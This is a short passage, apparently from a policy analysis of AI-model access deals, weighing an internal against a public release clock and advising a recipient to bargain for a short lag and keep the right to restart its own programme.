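The internal clock is better for a recipient if an embedded evaluator can read the provider's access logs. Without that access, the recipient would be promised a better date but could not tell when it had passed. It would then do better to accept the public clock, bargain for a very short lag, and keep the right to restart its own programme if the provider released no better model for, say, nine months.
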